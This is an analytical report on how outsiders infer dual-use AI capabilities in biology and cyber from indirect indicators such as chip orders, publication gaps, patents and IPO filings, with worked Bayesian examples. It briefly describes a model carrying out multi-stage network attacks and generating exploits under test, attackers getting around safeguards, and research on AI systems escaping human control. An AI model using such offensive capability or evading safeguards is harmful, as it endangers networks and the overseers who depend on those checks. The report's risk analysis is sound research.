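# Indirect indicators of dual-use AI capabilities in biology and cyber

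## What are indirect indicators, and what can they show?

An indirect indicator, or proxy, is an observable sign that tends to accompany a capability but does not measure it. Analysts of AI rely on them because companies and states publish only part of what they know about systems that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network. Examples include patents, job advertisements, chip orders, the pattern of model releases and the attacks that victims report.

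Suppose a laboratory buys 2,000 AI chips, hires four virologists and publishes nothing for a year. It could be a covert project to build AI tools for designing viruses, a vaccine start-up keeping quiet until it files its patents, or an AI developer that wants virologists to write safety tests for its next chatbot. An outsider who sees only these facts can conclude only that the laboratory can train or run sizeable models, that it employs people who could judge what those models produce about viruses, and that a harmful programme is perhaps somewhat more likely than it seemed before. How much more likely depends on how often innocent laboratories look like this one.

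AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes the same problem between states. In its example, American officials see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, but Beijing is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The essay responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed that great powers deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under this scheme, a false positive could start a conflict, and a false negative, such as spies missing a rival's powerful new model design, could leave their country outmatched.

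### Dual-use capability

In export control, "dual-use" means usable for both civilian and military purposes. CFG's policy brief *Double-edged tech* takes that definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. It notes that US rules on pathogen research use the term more broadly, for work that might affect public health, agriculture or national security. The broader sense suits AI better because the person misusing a model may be a criminal or a lone extremist rather than a military. In this sense, a dual-use AI capability is one that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm.

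In biology, for example, a model might predict how mutations in a virus's surface protein affect how tightly it binds to human cells. A vaccine developer can use the predictions to prepare for variants that have not yet appeared, and someone who wants a more infectious virus can use them to decide which mutations to try. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) describes the same tension across all four types of weapon: AI can improve detection and crisis response, but it can also enable more sophisticated weapons.

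The standard dual-use case in cyber is finding flaws in software, because defenders trying to repair a flaw and attackers trying to exploit it do much of the same work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for the model's developer, Anthropic, report that the improvements that made this general-purpose language model much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them.

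### Inputs, capability, intention and use

Anyone interpreting a trace can easily confuse inputs, capability, intention and use. Inputs are the chips, data, algorithms and skilled people that go into a system. Capability is what the finished system can do, intention is what its owners want from it, and use is what someone does with it. The outsider in the opening case has seen only inputs.

A laboratory's inputs, such as chips and spending, are a less reliable guide to its models' capabilities than they seem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, according to AI Frontiers, cost considerably less and needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. DeepSeek's developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who had ranked laboratories by their chips would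 have placed DeepSeek too low. It is just as possible to rank a laboratory too high, because it can spend heavily and still build a mediocre model.

Direct testing measures capability instead of inferring it from other evidence. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview network access in a controlled setting, directed it to attack, and observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Such testing requires access to the model, which outsiders usually lack. The test also did not show intention, because the model attacked on the testers' instructions.

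In *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) rates "distinguishability", or how well a rival can tell a civilian purpose from a military one, along the path from a model's inputs to its deployment. He rates it low for data, very low for algorithms, low to medium for computing power and medium for software systems. Only military hardware gets a high rating. A missile battery has few civilian uses, but a cluster of chips that models the climate can also run military simulations. The traces an outsider can see earliest are therefore among the least informative about purpose.

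Intention leaves little direct evidence, so observers mostly infer it from context, such as who the user is, who pays and what else the organisation does. Intention can also change faster than anything else on the list. A government that decides to use a civilian model for military purposes already has the chips and the staff, and Hickey points out that adapting a trained model to a new domain (fine-tuning) costs far less than training it.

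### General-purpose models and specialised tools

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. Someone has to collect the sequences and choose what the model should predict, so its inputs indicate at least which field the model is for. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, reflected this by setting a lower reporting threshold, as Hickey notes, for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general-purpose models.

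General-purpose models are harder to assess from indirect indicators, because their abilities in biology and cyber can arise as by-products. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, an outsider looking for signs of a hacking project at Anthropic would have found none.

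The blog post *Thoughts on Claude Mythos* (2026) challenges this account by suggesting that the cyber skills come mainly from explicit reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Unlike the blogger, Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but outsiders cannot check its statement. The disagreement matters for indirect indicators because deliberate training needs practice environments and people who can build them, and those might show up in contracts or job advertisements. The two accounts may also be closer than they look, since a model rewarded for finding and fixing bugs practises much of what an attacker needs.

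The chips, electricity and engineers used to build a general-purpose model are evidence of many abilities at once, so they don't show whether the model has a particular one. Every large AI developer has these resources, so they cannot distinguish the dangerous developers from the rest. This is why most indicators of dual-use capability are unspecific.

### Four questions for every indicator

An analyst who wants to know what a trace is worth can put four questions to it:

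1. What is its causal link to the capability?
2. Who else produces it?
3. How late does it appear?
4. How cheaply can somebody hide or fake it?

The number of software vulnerabilities found with an AI model depends on how much is spent on the search as well as on the model's capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was then 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A much more capable model could explain the increase, but earlier models might have found many of the same flaws had anyone spent as much on the search. Epoch AI left open how large the advance in finding vulnerabilities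 was.

The bigger problem is usually that something else could have produced the indicator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some methods for finding hidden sites may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a forecast that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will lengthen "mysteriously", which will be a sign that China is diverting components to itself. Longer delivery times could be such a sign, but a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would also cause them.

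The disclosure lag is the time between a capability or event and its appearance in the public record. When Carlini and colleagues published, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. Its policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's owner and making it public. Chip orders, by contrast, come before the model exists, so they can give early warning but are poor proof of what the model can do.

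Some traces are much harder to hide than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that of 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Concealing a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI processor) would be difficult, though the paper does not rule it out. Such a site would draw about 130 megawatts if it ran on H100s. Small experiments are much easier to hide. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to that analysis, researchers had developed about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable.

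Denial and deception means hiding true traces or planting false ones to mislead an observer. Withholding a paper or a job advertisement takes almost no effort, and inventing one takes little more. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap while flooding the information environment with disinformation and noise. If that is right, written traces should lose value faster than physical ones.

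### Bayes' rule for a single indicator

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a distinction from intelligence work between potential indicators, which are signs that would matter if they occurred, and indications, which are documented evidence that they have occurred. Listing the signs beforehand makes it harder to choose signs afterwards that fit a suspicion, and it lets an analyst learn from signs that do not appear.

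Bayes' rule states how much to learn. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the base rate, which is how probable a programme was before anyone saw the indicator. The likelihood ratio is the share of real programmes that show the indicator, divided by the share of innocent organisations that show it.

Suppose that 5% of laboratories of a certain kind run a harmful programme, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that an indicator appears in 80% of the laboratories with such a programme and 40% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so seeing the indicator raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. If the indicator is absent, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, and the odds fall to 1 to 57, a probability of about 1.7%.

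Counting laboratories gives the same result. Among 1,000 such laboratories, 50 run a programme and 950 do not. The indicator appears at 40 of the 50 and at 380 of the 950, so 40 of the 420 laboratories that show it run a programme. An analyst who assumed that all 420 did, because four in five real programmes show the indicator, would be wrong about the other 380.

Now let the guilty laboratories hide. If concealment cuts the 80% to 40%, the indicator is equally common in both groups and the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability stays at 5% whether the indicator appears or not. Stronger concealment reverses the sign:

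| Share of real programmes showing the indicator | Share of innocent organisations showing it | Probability if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 2.6% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, openness slightly lowers suspicion of a laboratory and its absence slightly raises it. Suspicion remains low even then, since more than nine in ten of the laboratories that show no openness are innocent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which assesses open-source methods for detecting AI systems that escape human control, similarly recommends analysing absences for screening but advises against making it a primary tool, partly because of false positives.

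In the middle row, an analyst who does not know about the concealment reports 9.5% if he sees the indicator and 1.7% if he doesn't, when he should stay at 5% either way. The second error is probably worse, because it leads him to relax.

An indicator's rarity in innocent organisations matters more than its frequency in real programmes. An indicator that appears in only 40% of real programmes but in 2% of innocent organisations has a likelihood ratio of 20, and seeing it raises the probability from 5% to about 51%. With the original ratio of 2, somebody who starts at 20% ends at 33%, so two careful people with different priors can still disagree about the same chip order.

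All these percentages are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to come by. Nobody has a census of secret programmes, so the share that would show a given trace is always partly a guess. The share of innocent organisations that show it is easier to estimate, because an analyst can go and count them. (Combining several indicators takes further care, since traces with a common cause partly repeat one another.)

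### Who draws these inferences

Intelligence services can draw on the widest range of traces. Scher suggests they could use financial data to detect chip rentals and hiring, alongside intercepted communications and human sources. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, systematically reads the open scientific literature. Regulators can require domestic companies to file reports, but they see foreign laboratories only from the outside, as everyone else does.

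Think tanks work mostly from public material. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out a "watchboard" for following Chinese work on general AI, with lists of indicators and keywords. Journalists pick up indicators from reports and sources. Rival companies understand the technology best but also have the most obvious stake in what the indicators show. Anthropic, for example, has published an assessment of the gap between American and Chinese AI, in which it credits US export controls with defending a substantial American lead in computing power.

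The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common belief among strategists that great powers, the best-equipped of these observers, will have a clear sense of how far their rivals' AI has advanced.

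## How much goes unpublished, and does silence carry information?

The published record is the easiest trace to collect, and most outside observers start there. It has gaps, so an observer needs to know how much is missing and whether a gap is evidence that someone has something to hide.

### Never published, published late, or published without the details

Some work is never published. If a company finds a better way to train models and tells nobody, outsiders will underrate the company and be unable to work out by how much.

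Other work is published late. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a report on the element later named plutonium, but the journal didn't print it until 1946, after the war. Delays in cyber are usually far shorter; Anthropic, for example, sets a limit of 135 days for software flaws. Late publication comes too late to serve as a warning, but it lets analysts check whether what they inferred at the time was right.

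Other work is published on time but leaves out important details. A developer may announce a model and report its test scores without disclosing its size, its training data or the test settings. These omissions are easy to overlook in a long document, but the missing details are often the ones that matter for assessing dual-use capability. For example, a finding that a model gave little help with a biological task is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the testers set, how hard they tried to get useful answers from it and who judged the answers.

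### Why developers withhold

The most obvious reason not to publish is commercial, since a rival can copy a research result for far less than it cost to find. Many algorithmic innovations take only a handful of chips to develop, as Scher notes, so a competitor who read about one would often not need a large data centre to reproduce it. Disclosure also carries legal risk, because a company that lists its training data makes it easier for others to bring copyright claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one such case.

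The security reason for not publishing is that explaining exactly how a company protects its trained models would help thieves and rival states steal them. The best precedent is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi's group in New York withheld its measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much this hindered the German project, but it is hard to argue that publishing would have been better.

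The public-safety reason for withholding details is that some help attackers more than anyone else. In cyber, this reason is usually temporary, because the details of a flaw do much less harm once developers have repaired it. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that reaches everyone within weeks, so a dangerous method can stay dangerous for years.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that journals keep abstracts open and give detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, as some genetic databases already do. It argues that papers contain sensitive technical detail, that language models can adapt that detail for people with little training, and that commercial DNA synthesis and automated laboratories might then let such people act on it. The paper's own data are relevant only to the first of these claims.

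Withholding research for any of these reasons makes it harder to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, points out that outside researchers are less able to reproduce results or verify safety claims when developers keep their training code private. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies, since each results in the same missing paper. A company's own explanation doesn't settle the question, because a company protecting a trade secret may well prefer to cite public safety.

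### How many papers AI companies lead

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026 before peer review, examines 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion each. Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis counted the papers for which each company had supplied the first or last author, the positions that usually mark who led the work. They found that 166 of the companies (52.4%) had never led a paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers that appeared worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%.

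Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the group's papers and drew 92% of its citations. OpenAI alone drew 39.4% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

The count leaves out blogs and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their models. One example is the assessment of Mythos Preview by Carlini and colleagues, from which outsiders learned more about AI and hacking than they do from most journal articles. The count also misses papers that list company staff only as middle authors. The preprint acknowledges that its method could not detect research that circulated only inside a company or appeared under undisclosed affiliations. It also covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Microsoft.

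A company may publish nothing because it has nothing to publish, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone looking for hidden capability. Ioannidis also criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company that claimed to diagnose hundreds of diseases from a single drop of blood. No peer-reviewed paper validated its technology, and the company turned out to be a fraud. An observer who took its silence as a sign of a secret breakthrough would have been wrong. Many of the 166 companies may sell products built on somebody else's model.

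### What companies leave out

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers by how many of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, chips, energy and cost; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses it and whether the developer reports misuse. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. The mean was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 mean of 37. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

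The fall from 58 to 40 is not a like-for-like comparison, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, often with new information, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns that the criteria changed. Most companies that appear in both editions still scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Part of these drops may have occurred because the new indicators were harder to meet.

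Individual disclosures are easier to compare. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computation used to train its model (6 × 10²³ FLOP, or arithmetic operations), the energy consumed and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it reported none of these.

The total score is an imprecise measure for someone interested in biology or cyber. A company earns as much for disclosing its water use in training as for disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks. It also earns a point for describing its measures against model theft, which it may have good reason to keep secret. The detailed findings are more useful. Most companies publish tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests, so an outsider can't rule out that a high test score partly reflects memorised answers. The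 index also covers disclosure of each developer's five largest government contracts. The use and impact of models are among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

Stanford HAI found the same pattern using a different source, Epoch AI's list of notable models. Of the 95 models from 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a census, but it includes the systems that matter most here. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

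This selective nondisclosure distorts the published figures. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they probably understate growth in model size because some of the most resource-intensive models are missing from the data.

Training compute is harder to hide, because Epoch AI can often estimate it from the hardware a developer used or from the model's design and data. Without that information, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. An analyst who then cites that estimate as evidence of the model's ability is counting the same benchmark scores twice.

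### Published tests of old models

Independent researchers publish a great deal about what AI can do, but much of it concerns models that had already been surpassed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly literature, and found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested named language models. For the 12,668 papers it could score, it compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

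The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Few papers state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more likely to choose a recent model, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. The estimate also depends on how "ChatGPT" is interpreted, because the name has referred to several models. The main analysis treats it as GPT-3.5 when a paper gives no version, and taking the date into account instead lowers the median to 9.01. It seems safe to conclude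 that the typical paper tests an outdated model, but how outdated is much less certain.

The papers come from medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not biosecurity or offensive cyber, where the gap could be larger or smaller. Specialist testers sometimes get early access, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview, but they may withhold their most worrying results.

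A warning about negative results does carry over. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. When such an abstract reports that AI cannot do a task, the finding may hold for a two-year-old model but not for the current one. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) report whether the testers had switched reasoning on. The comparison covers only publicly available models, so the true gap would be wider if a developer was keeping back a stronger one.

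### Papers per job advertisement

A fall in the number of papers would be good evidence of growing secrecy if the amount of research had stayed the same. In *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (2020), Page and Heston, writing for CSET's forecasting project Foretell, tried to allow for changes in the amount of research with a simple ratio:

publication ratio = AI papers in a year ÷ advertisements for machine-learning researchers in that year

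Page and Heston compared the number of AI papers from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft with the number of job advertisements the companies posted. They used advertisements because they had staff numbers for only two dates, and they checked across 20 companies that those with more advertisements also had more researchers. From 2013 to 2019, the five companies' output of AI papers stayed roughly constant while their advertisements increased more than sevenfold, so the ratio of papers to advertisements fell to about a seventh of its starting value or less. The ratio still fell when they left out Amazon, which was hiring unusually fast.

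The result has two possible explanations. The companies may have decided to publish a smaller share of what they found, or they may have been as open as ever while the research itself changed, either because more of it went into products and produced nothing worth a paper or because each paper took more work. Page and Heston do not choose between the two. The ratio's denominator is also a problem because it counts advertised vacancies, not staff. If staff began to change jobs more often, the ratio would fall even if the research and the companies' openness stayed the same.

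Following individual authors would help separate these explanations, because the ratio combines established authors with new hires. If a company had become more secretive, people who used to publish often would stop while still working there. If it had hired hundreds of people for product work, the established authors would keep publishing and the new hires would publish little from the start.

Nobody appears to have extended the series past 2019. The nearest later figure, from the preprint on AI unicorns, is eight frequent authors among OpenAI's 4,500 employees. But that is a single snapshot of a different company, and the 4,500 includes staff who do no research.

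### Flerov and the missing fission papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from a gap in the journals that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by anything. By early 1942 Flerov was a Soviet air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, and he went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, along with the names of the leading physicists who used to write them. He wrote to Stalin about his conclusion in April 1942.

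Flerov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940, and by 1942 their government was paying for bomb research. He was also well placed to interpret the missing papers. Physicists had published around a hundred papers on fission in about a year after its discovery at the end of 1938, so he knew the normal rate. The same journals were still full of papers from other branches of physics, which counted against a general wartime collapse in publishing, and the physicists who had stopped publishing were the ones a bomb project would recruit.

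At least part of the gap had an innocent explanation, because many American physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. Flerov also had good evidence of what the Americans intended but very little of how far they had got. Their first reactor did not run until December 1942, eight months after his letter.

His timing was also lucky. Physicists stopped publishing in 1940 mainly as a precaution against Germany. At the time, the American government's uranium research amounted to a committee with a tiny budget. Someone who noticed the silence that autumn and drew the same conclusion would have been wrong, or at least far too early.

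It is unclear how much the letter achieved, because Soviet intelligence had already obtained British documents about a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941. People retell Flerov's story because he was right, and a physicist who mistakenly saw something sinister in a journal would have been forgotten. Because of this selection effect, we can learn little from one famous success about how often the method works.

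### When silence informs

We can infer little from a research group's silence unless we know how often it published before. If a group publishes an average of λ papers a year on a topic, and the papers appear independently of one another, the chance that it publishes none in a given year is e^−λ (the Poisson formula). That chance is 37% for a group that averages one paper a year and about 0.25% for a group that averages six, so only the second group's empty year needs an explanation. Papers tend to come in bunches, around conference deadlines for instance, so the true chance of an empty year is somewhat higher.

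The explanation can still be innocent. A grant runs out, the senior author changes jobs or the topic goes out of fashion. Suppose that 1% of such groups begin secret work in a given year and that 90% of those go quiet, as do 10% of the others for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is 9, and silence raises the probability of secret work from 1% to about 8%. Now suppose that companies tighten their publication rules for everyone, so that 60% of the innocent groups go quiet as well. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability after seeing the silence is only about 1.5%. (These figures are invented too.)

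Silence is now too common among AI companies to distinguish one from another. More than half of the AI unicorns have never led a paper, and developers withhold the training code of most notable models. Even a sudden stop in disclosure may mean little. AI21 Labs gave a precise figure for its training compute and then, within a year, gave none, but it dropped its energy and carbon figures at the same time. This looks like a change in reporting policy and gives no reason to suspect anything about biology or cyber.

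A sudden stop is more informative when it is selective. If a developer keeps publishing about vision, coding and mathematics but its papers on modelling viruses cease while their authors still work there, a general change of policy would not explain the gap. Caution would, because a responsible laboratory worried about misuse would stop publishing on the same topics that a hostile one would want to hide. Selective silence is therefore better evidence that someone considers a topic sensitive than of what they are doing with it.

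A halt in publishing also takes time to detect. Gringras and Salahshoor put the typical delay between submission and publication at about 180 days, so a group that stopped submitting papers to journals in January would keep appearing in them until about July. If it had averaged six papers a year, another six months would have to pass without one before the probability of such a gap arising by chance fell to 5%. The total wait would be about a year, though tracking preprints, which appear within days, would shorten it. A group that knows its papers are being counted can also keep publishing harmless ones under the same names.

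### The earlier rate in cyber and in biology

Military and intelligence hacking units have never routinely published their methods, so there is no earlier publication rate to compare with and their silence carries almost no information. Companies and academics do publish on software flaws, usually after the flaws are fixed, so a sharp drop in reports from a productive team could mean that it has started withholding its discoveries.

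Biology has a much richer open record, including on sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 whose titles or abstracts contained terms connected with official lists of controlled agents and research of concern. GPT-4.1 then scored the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria for dual-use content. The team flagged the 232 preprints that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

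The 23% covers only preprints that the keyword search had already picked out as the most likely candidates, not biology preprints in general. If the same share held for all 2,361 preprints the search found, the flagged papers would make up about 1% of the full collection. The scores are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second language model gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's repeated runs did not agree closely enough on any criterion to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and human experts did not check the scores on a large scale. Neither model was given the full papers, where most of the sensitive detail would be.

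The exercise suggests that open biology regularly includes work with dual-use content, much of it with an obvious public-health purpose. Such a paper is therefore weak evidence against its authors. Because this work is regularly published, an established group that suddenly stopped publishing on one of these topics would be easier to notice than a hacking team that had never published.

Controlled access would preserve some of this information. If journals kept abstracts open and restricted only the methods, outsiders could still see who was working on what and notice when they stopped publishing. If authors withheld whole papers, outsiders would lose that evidence and, over time, the baseline publication rate they need to judge whether a later silence is unusual.

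## What do patents, company filings and procurement notices reveal?

A company can stop publishing papers at any time, but it has less control over its filings. Patent offices, securities regulators, safety laws and public buyers set rules about what a filing must contain and when it becomes public. These rules make filings easier to interpret than papers, because an observer knows what they should contain. However, most of the rules exist to serve investors, inventors and suppliers, and only the safety laws address dangerous capabilities.

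### Patents

Applying for a patent is voluntary. A patent usually lets an inventor stop others from using the invention for 20 years, and in return the inventor must describe it well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Most patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. That is a long delay in AI, where Anthropic went from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months. An American applicant who doesn't seek protection abroad can also ask the office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent.

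Some applications stay secret for much longer. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. William Friedman, an American army codebreaker, applied for a patent on a cipher system in 1933, and the office did not grant it until 2000. Private inventors can receive these orders too. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received one for a cipher device, but the government withdrew the order after protests. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force, but that total does not show how many concern AI.

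Companies often file patents to block rivals, to have something to trade in licensing disputes or to impress investors. The law does not require a working prototype, and Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, held dozens of patents. Local governments in China subsidized patent applications for years, so Chinese patent counts partly reflected the subsidies.

A patent is better evidence of an organisation's interests than of its abilities. For example, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms. An observer can infer from these patents that people there work on military problems, but not that the algorithms would be effective in combat.

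AI developers often prefer to keep their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training methods as trade secrets. A trade secret requires no filing and lasts as long as the owner can keep it. A patent application would reveal the method to competitors, and the patent would be hard to enforce because its owner can't see what a rival runs in its own data centre. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US federal appeals court also ruled that merely applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A lack of patents is therefore almost no evidence that a developer lacks a capability.

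Patents are more useful indicators in biology than in cyber. Biotechnology companies usually need them because competitors can analyse and copy the molecules they sell, and their applications have to list the protein and gene sequences they disclose. Several applications with laboratory results for newly designed proteins would be fairly good evidence that the applicant can design proteins that work. They might not show that AI designed them, because the law requires applicants to explain how to make and use a molecule, not how they arrived at it. A covert weapons project has no reason to apply for a patent. In cyber, companies patent ways to detect intruders, but few people would patent an exploit, since it loses its value once the software's owner reads about it.

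### Company accounts and prospectuses

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must publish quarterly and annual reports. The largest must do so within 40 days of the end of a quarter and 60 days of the end of the year. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, usually on Form S-1. Most private companies file none of these documents, so outsiders knew little about the finances of the leading AI start-ups until those companies began preparing to go public.

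Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 1 June 2026. It published the prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has also submitted a draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but had not released a public version by early November. Its president, Greg Brockman, said then that he thought the company would list in 2027, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

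Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that people could misuse AI, "for example to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also says that attackers may get around its safeguards, that staff may switch them off by accident, and that it may fail to recognise a capability it ought to restrict. It adds that it verifies customers more or less thoroughly depending on how they reach its models. This last admission is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it points to where misuse would be hardest to detect.

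Anthropic's prospectus does not show how capable its models are in biology or cyber. A company that warns investors of a risk is better protected if they later sue, so its lawyers have good reason to list every serious danger. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down. Either way, a developer with a weak model could publish the same warning about biological weapons as one with a strong model, so the warning's likelihood ratio as evidence of capability is close to 1.

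The financial figures are more precise. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November lists commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Totals depend on what the analyst includes: the *Wall Street Journal* counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements alone, while thezvi put all the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion before the amended filing.

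None of these figures separates biology or cyber from everything else. The same chips train new models and answer customers' questions, and a company has to itemise only what would matter to investors. If Anthropic spent $10 million on a specialised model for designing viral proteins, that would be about 0.014% of the $69.8 billion due within a year. This is far too little to notice, though it might matter more to a biosecurity analyst than the rest of the budget. Purchase commitments show only that a company expects to have a lot of computing power, and data-centre permits can show where some of it will be.

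Other companies' filings can reveal information about a private company before it files anything itself. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor commentary written while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, notes that a competitor's S-1 had already disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counts 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. A mention can be trivial, so the number of useful filings is surely much smaller. Still, a company may be unable to hide a large purchase if its supplier is listed and has to disclose the sale.

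### Safety disclosures required by law

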